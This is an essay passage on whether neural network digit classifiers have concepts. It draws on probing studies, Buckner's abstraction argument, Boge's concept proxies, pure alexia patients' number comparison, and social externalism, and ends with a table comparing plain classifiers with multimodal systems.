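To test causation, the researchers found the direction in a network's activations that best separated the layouts and removed the differences along it. Detectors for layout then performed at or near chance. But when the same network had to name the class, it still told a "dax" from its vertical counterpart far more often than chance. The name apparently depended on a different part of the activations from the one where the detectors had found the layout.

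The network may represent a "dax" as a single whole, alongside separate representations of its parts, and use only the whole to name it. That would count against Fodor's account if the parts played no role in producing the whole. Or the researchers may not have removed all the layout information. Their method removes only information that can be separated by a straight boundary, and they reported results after removing one direction. When they removed more directions, the networks got worse at everything. Lovering and Pavlick don't decide between these explanations.

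They also looked for signs that the parts produce the whole across successive layers. If a layer gets the shape right 90% of the time, the layout 90% and the edge 80%, and the mistakes are independent, it should get all three right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, of the time. Accuracy in naming the class was usually close to this kind of prediction, and the parts became detectable in earlier layers than the classes did. On individual images, though, the class implied by the parts often differed from the class read directly from the network's activations, except near the last layer. This is inconclusive, since two unreliable detectors would also often disagree.

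The study's classes combine their parts in the simplest way, since a "dax" is anything that is horizontal, oval and clean. Order also matters in numerals, because 17 and 71 contain the same digits. A plain classifier reads one digit at a time and never has to represent their order, so it gives no evidence of having Fodor's kind of concept. The study's results do show, however, that neural networks can have some of the structure he requires.

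### Abstraction without the rest

In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that convolutional networks, which use small filters, help explain abstraction, an important part of human thought. Empiricists hold that people derive abstract ideas from experience, but critics object that they never explained how. Buckner answers that these networks convert an image step by step into forms in which members of a category look more and more alike, despite differences in position, angle or size. He calls this transformational abstraction.

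Suppose, for example, that a filter detects slanting strokes at four neighbouring positions. For one 7 it outputs 0, 9, 0, 0, and for another, written slightly further to the left, it outputs 9, 0, 0, 0. If the next stage keeps only the larger number from each pair, both outputs become 9, 0. The network has discarded a difference in position that doesn't matter for reading a 7. Buckner argues that this is a distinct kind of processing and resembles the brain's mechanism for abstraction.

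This is probably the best case that a digit classifier has part of what people have. But the philosopher Edmund Husserl pressed an old objection to empiricism that applies here. Any two things are alike in some respects, so abstracting from similar examples already requires a way to pick out the respects that count. For a digit classifier, people did this when they labelled the images. The network didn't discover that a barred 7 belongs with a plain 7 and a 1 does not. This kind of abstraction also doesn't supply the inferences that the trained parrot lacks.

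Boge calls what networks have *functional concept proxies*. Such a proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but fails to play it in at least one other. A digit classifier's proxies would play that role in labelling MNIST images, but not in explaining why a 7 might be a badly written 1.

Boge accepts that the automatic door in his example has a proxy for the concept of a person, but says it has one only because its designers put it there. He is interested in networks' ability to develop proxies for things that nobody specified. In an MNIST network, the labels supply the ten digits, so a pattern for loops in a hidden layer would be a better example of such a proxy.

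Boge has two main reasons for withholding the word "concept". One comes from the scene-generating networks that López-Rubio discusses. In pictures of bedrooms, some units produced greyish-violet smudges instead of objects such as beds, and researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that if the network treats smudges as belonging in a bedroom as much as beds do, it has probably learned only which patches of pixels go together. This is suggestive but not decisive. People sometimes see meaningless patterns, for instance during a migraine, and we don't doubt that they have the concept of a bed. The smudges could similarly come from a fault in how the network generates pictures.

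His other reason is that people can enrich a concept by connecting it with new ones. A student who begins a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", but she later links it to proteins, diabetes and antibiotics. A network usually has a fixed structure, and training reduces one predefined loss. Boge also cites Andy Clark's view that someone with a concept can adapt what they know to a new *kind* of problem. A person who learned to read 7s in ink can recognise one laid out in pebbles or traced on her palm. An MNIST classifier takes only images as input, so it can't be given the traced 7.

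On Freiesleben's account, someone can partly learn a concept. He gives concepts a functional role as well as an abstractional one, so someone who has learned a concept can do certain things with it. A child has learned addition if she can solve moderately difficult problems she hasn't met before. If she can add positive numbers but not negative ones, she has learned the concept to some degree.

It would be odd to say that this child has no concept of addition, even though what she has might count as a proxy by Boge's definition, because it works for some problems and fails for others. The difference between her and the classifier must be that she can later extend what she knows about adding to negative numbers, by connecting it with what she learns about debts or temperatures below zero. Whether a system can extend a concept therefore seems to matter more than whether it fails at some task.

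Freiesleben also uses "represent" in a weaker sense than most philosophers of mind do. It is the sense in which the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's laws, even though an equation has no mind. So even a network that clearly represented loops in this sense might not have a mental representation of them.

### What "3 is less than 5" requires

A person who reads the numerals 3 and 5 can also judge that 3 is less than 5. People take longer to decide that 9 is larger than 8 than to decide that 9 is larger than 5. This suggests that a numeral brings to mind a quantity, which can be close to or far from another.

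A digit classifier has no such quantities, since it would work the same way if its labels were the names of colours. An engineer could add a line of code that compares two labels as numbers, or a table with the answer for each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits. The program would then always give the correct output that 3 is less than 5, but it still couldn't tell that a plate with three apples has fewer than a plate with five.

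Brain damage can separate naming a numeral from knowing its quantity. Cohen and Dehaene (1995), in *Number processing in pure alexia*, studied two men who could still speak and write but had lost the ability to read after strokes at the back of the left hemisphere. Each wrote 30 dictated words without a spelling error but could read at most two of them when he later saw them in print.

| Task | Errors, first patient | Errors, second patient |
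|---|---|---|
| Name a single digit | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| Read a pair such as 2 4 as "two, four" (errors per digit) | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Read the same pair as "twenty-four" (errors per digit) | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| Add two printed digits | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| Point to the larger of two digits | 5.0% | 0% |
| Read two two-digit numerals aloud (errors per pair) | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| Point to the larger of two two-digit numerals | 0% | 0% |

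The men could still do arithmetic. When they heard the sums, the first patient made no mistakes in 40 and the second made two in 20. When they read the sums in printed digits, they misread the digits but nearly always added the misread numbers correctly. For example, when shown 2 and 4, the first patient said that four and six make ten.

Comparing numerals may be easier than naming them, since you can tell that 52 is larger than 47 just by knowing that one is fifty-something and the other forty-something. To check whether this explained why the patients compared numerals better than they named them, Cohen and Dehaene counted the pairs for which the names a patient gave didn't preserve the order of size. This happened on 22.7% of pairs for the first patient and 38.6% for the second. If the patients had based their comparisons on the same misreadings, they should have pointed to the wrong numeral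 about that often, but neither made a mistake in 44 comparisons.

Cohen and Dehaene suggest that both hemispheres can identify digits, but that the right one can pass on only the quantity a digit stands for, not its name. This fits studies of people whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. When a pair of digits reaches only the right hemisphere, these people can often indicate the larger one but generally can't read digits aloud.

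The two patients often couldn't produce the right label for a numeral, yet they knew how its quantity compared with others. A digit classifier produces the right label but has no information about quantity. A correct label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding the number.

Classifiers' mistakes also differ from those that suggest the loss of a concept. Boge cites research on people with Alzheimer's disease, who tend to fail on the same item whether they have to name it, sort it or match its word to a picture. In pure alexia, failure depends on the task, so the concept seems to be intact and only one way of reaching it is damaged. We could test a network similarly by damaging whatever it uses to recognise 7s and seeing which of its other abilities suffer. But a plain classifier has no other abilities with 7s, so the test can't be applied to it.

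Numerals can also influence people who don't consciously see them. In a 1998 experiment, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to press one key if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number, a different numeral appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, which kept people from noticing it. People answered faster when the hidden numeral was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, even when one was a digit and the other a written word.

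People might have learned to connect particular shapes with particular keys, which could explain part of this effect. But a later study also found it with hidden numerals that had never appeared as visible targets. The quantity a numeral represents can apparently affect a person's decision even when the person isn't aware of seeing the numeral.

If so, a system doesn't have to experience a numeral each time it uses its meaning. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, would still deny that a machine without any consciousness could have concepts. They hold that unconscious mental states are about things only because of some connection with consciousness. The experiment doesn't refute them, because the participants were conscious people who could see the same numerals when nothing hid them.

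### Sharing a concept through language

People can share a concept even if they know very little about what it applies to. In an example by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. He is still using the ordinary concept of arthritis rather than a private one, because he means by the word what other speakers mean and would accept a doctor's correction. Burge and Hilary Putnam developed this idea into social externalism, the view that what a person's concepts refer to depends partly on how other people use the same words.

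Some philosophers think machines could share our concepts in the same way. Imagine a medical chatbot that asks users about their symptoms and recommends treatment. It has no skin, but it uses the word "rash" as its users do and changes its use when they correct it. If its task is to find out about rashes, and it can combine what it represents about them in many ways, social externalism gives some reason to say it has the concept of a rash. The argument doesn't extend to a system whose only task is to predict the next word, because that system would need to represent only words.

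A digit classifier meets one of these requirements better than a word predictor does. Its designers made it to detect 7s, so its output can be about 7s and can be mistaken about a particular figure. Training uses labels to correct its errors, much as a teacher corrects a child's, but this correction stops when training ends. The classifier also can't combine "7" with anything else. We could reasonably say that it represents 7s without having a concept of them.

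### Systems that also talk and act

A network wouldn't meet more of these conditions just by being larger. With ten times as many units, an MNIST classifier would still have ten labels and one task. It could meet more of them if it used the same category for other purposes.

Boge expected that attributing concepts to networks would be easier to defend for systems with several kinds of input, and such systems are now common. A model that handles both images and text can read a 7 in a photograph, add 5 to it, explain why the figure might be a 1, and answer questions about 7s without an image. A delivery robot could use the digit to choose a door. Freiesleben considers generative networks more promising than classifiers, because producing an example takes a richer set of concepts than labelling one.

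These systems behave as if they met the conditions on inference and recombination. It is harder to establish whether they meet Fodor's condition on causes. A system might use one representation of 7 for reading, adding and explaining, or it might have learned a separate pattern for each. To find out, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether all the uses change together. Lovering and Pavlick's results show how difficult that is even with 18 artificial classes.

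Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, say that image recognisers appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes, and large language models some understanding of language. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk that has not been peer reviewed, is more cautious. It proposes testing machines with methods developed for animals, infants and people with brain injuries. It also suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that this may reveal something essential to concepts but largely overlooked by earlier research.

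Unusual mistakes don't by themselves show that a concept is missing. The patient who misread 2 and 4 as 4 and 6 and then added them correctly made a mistake that healthy readers don't make, but still understood numbers. Unusual mistakes are stronger evidence of a missing concept if they show that a system can't connect its different uses of a category, for instance if it says that 3 is less than 5 but can't use this to choose the smaller pile.

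The last column of the table describes a system that can also use digits in conversation or action. The verdicts in that column are about behaviour unless otherwise noted.

| Condition | Plain digit classifier | System that also uses digits in language or action |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts reliably | Yes, for digits like those in its training | Yes, if it reads digits well |
| Sorts by similarity, with graded results | Yes, roughly | Yes, roughly |
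| Abstracts from differences that don't matter | Yes, with the labels as a guide | Yes |
| Uses the category in inferences | No | Yes, to a large extent |
| Recombines it with other concepts | No | Yes, to a large extent |
| Uses it when no example is present | No | Yes |
| Has reusable parts that cause its behaviour (Fodor) | No evidence for digits | Unsettled, since behaviour alone can't show it |
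| Extends the category to new kinds of problem | No | Partly |
| Connects the numeral with a quantity | No | Yes, if it can also compare and count things |
| Has conscious experience, if concepts need it | No evidence | Disputed |
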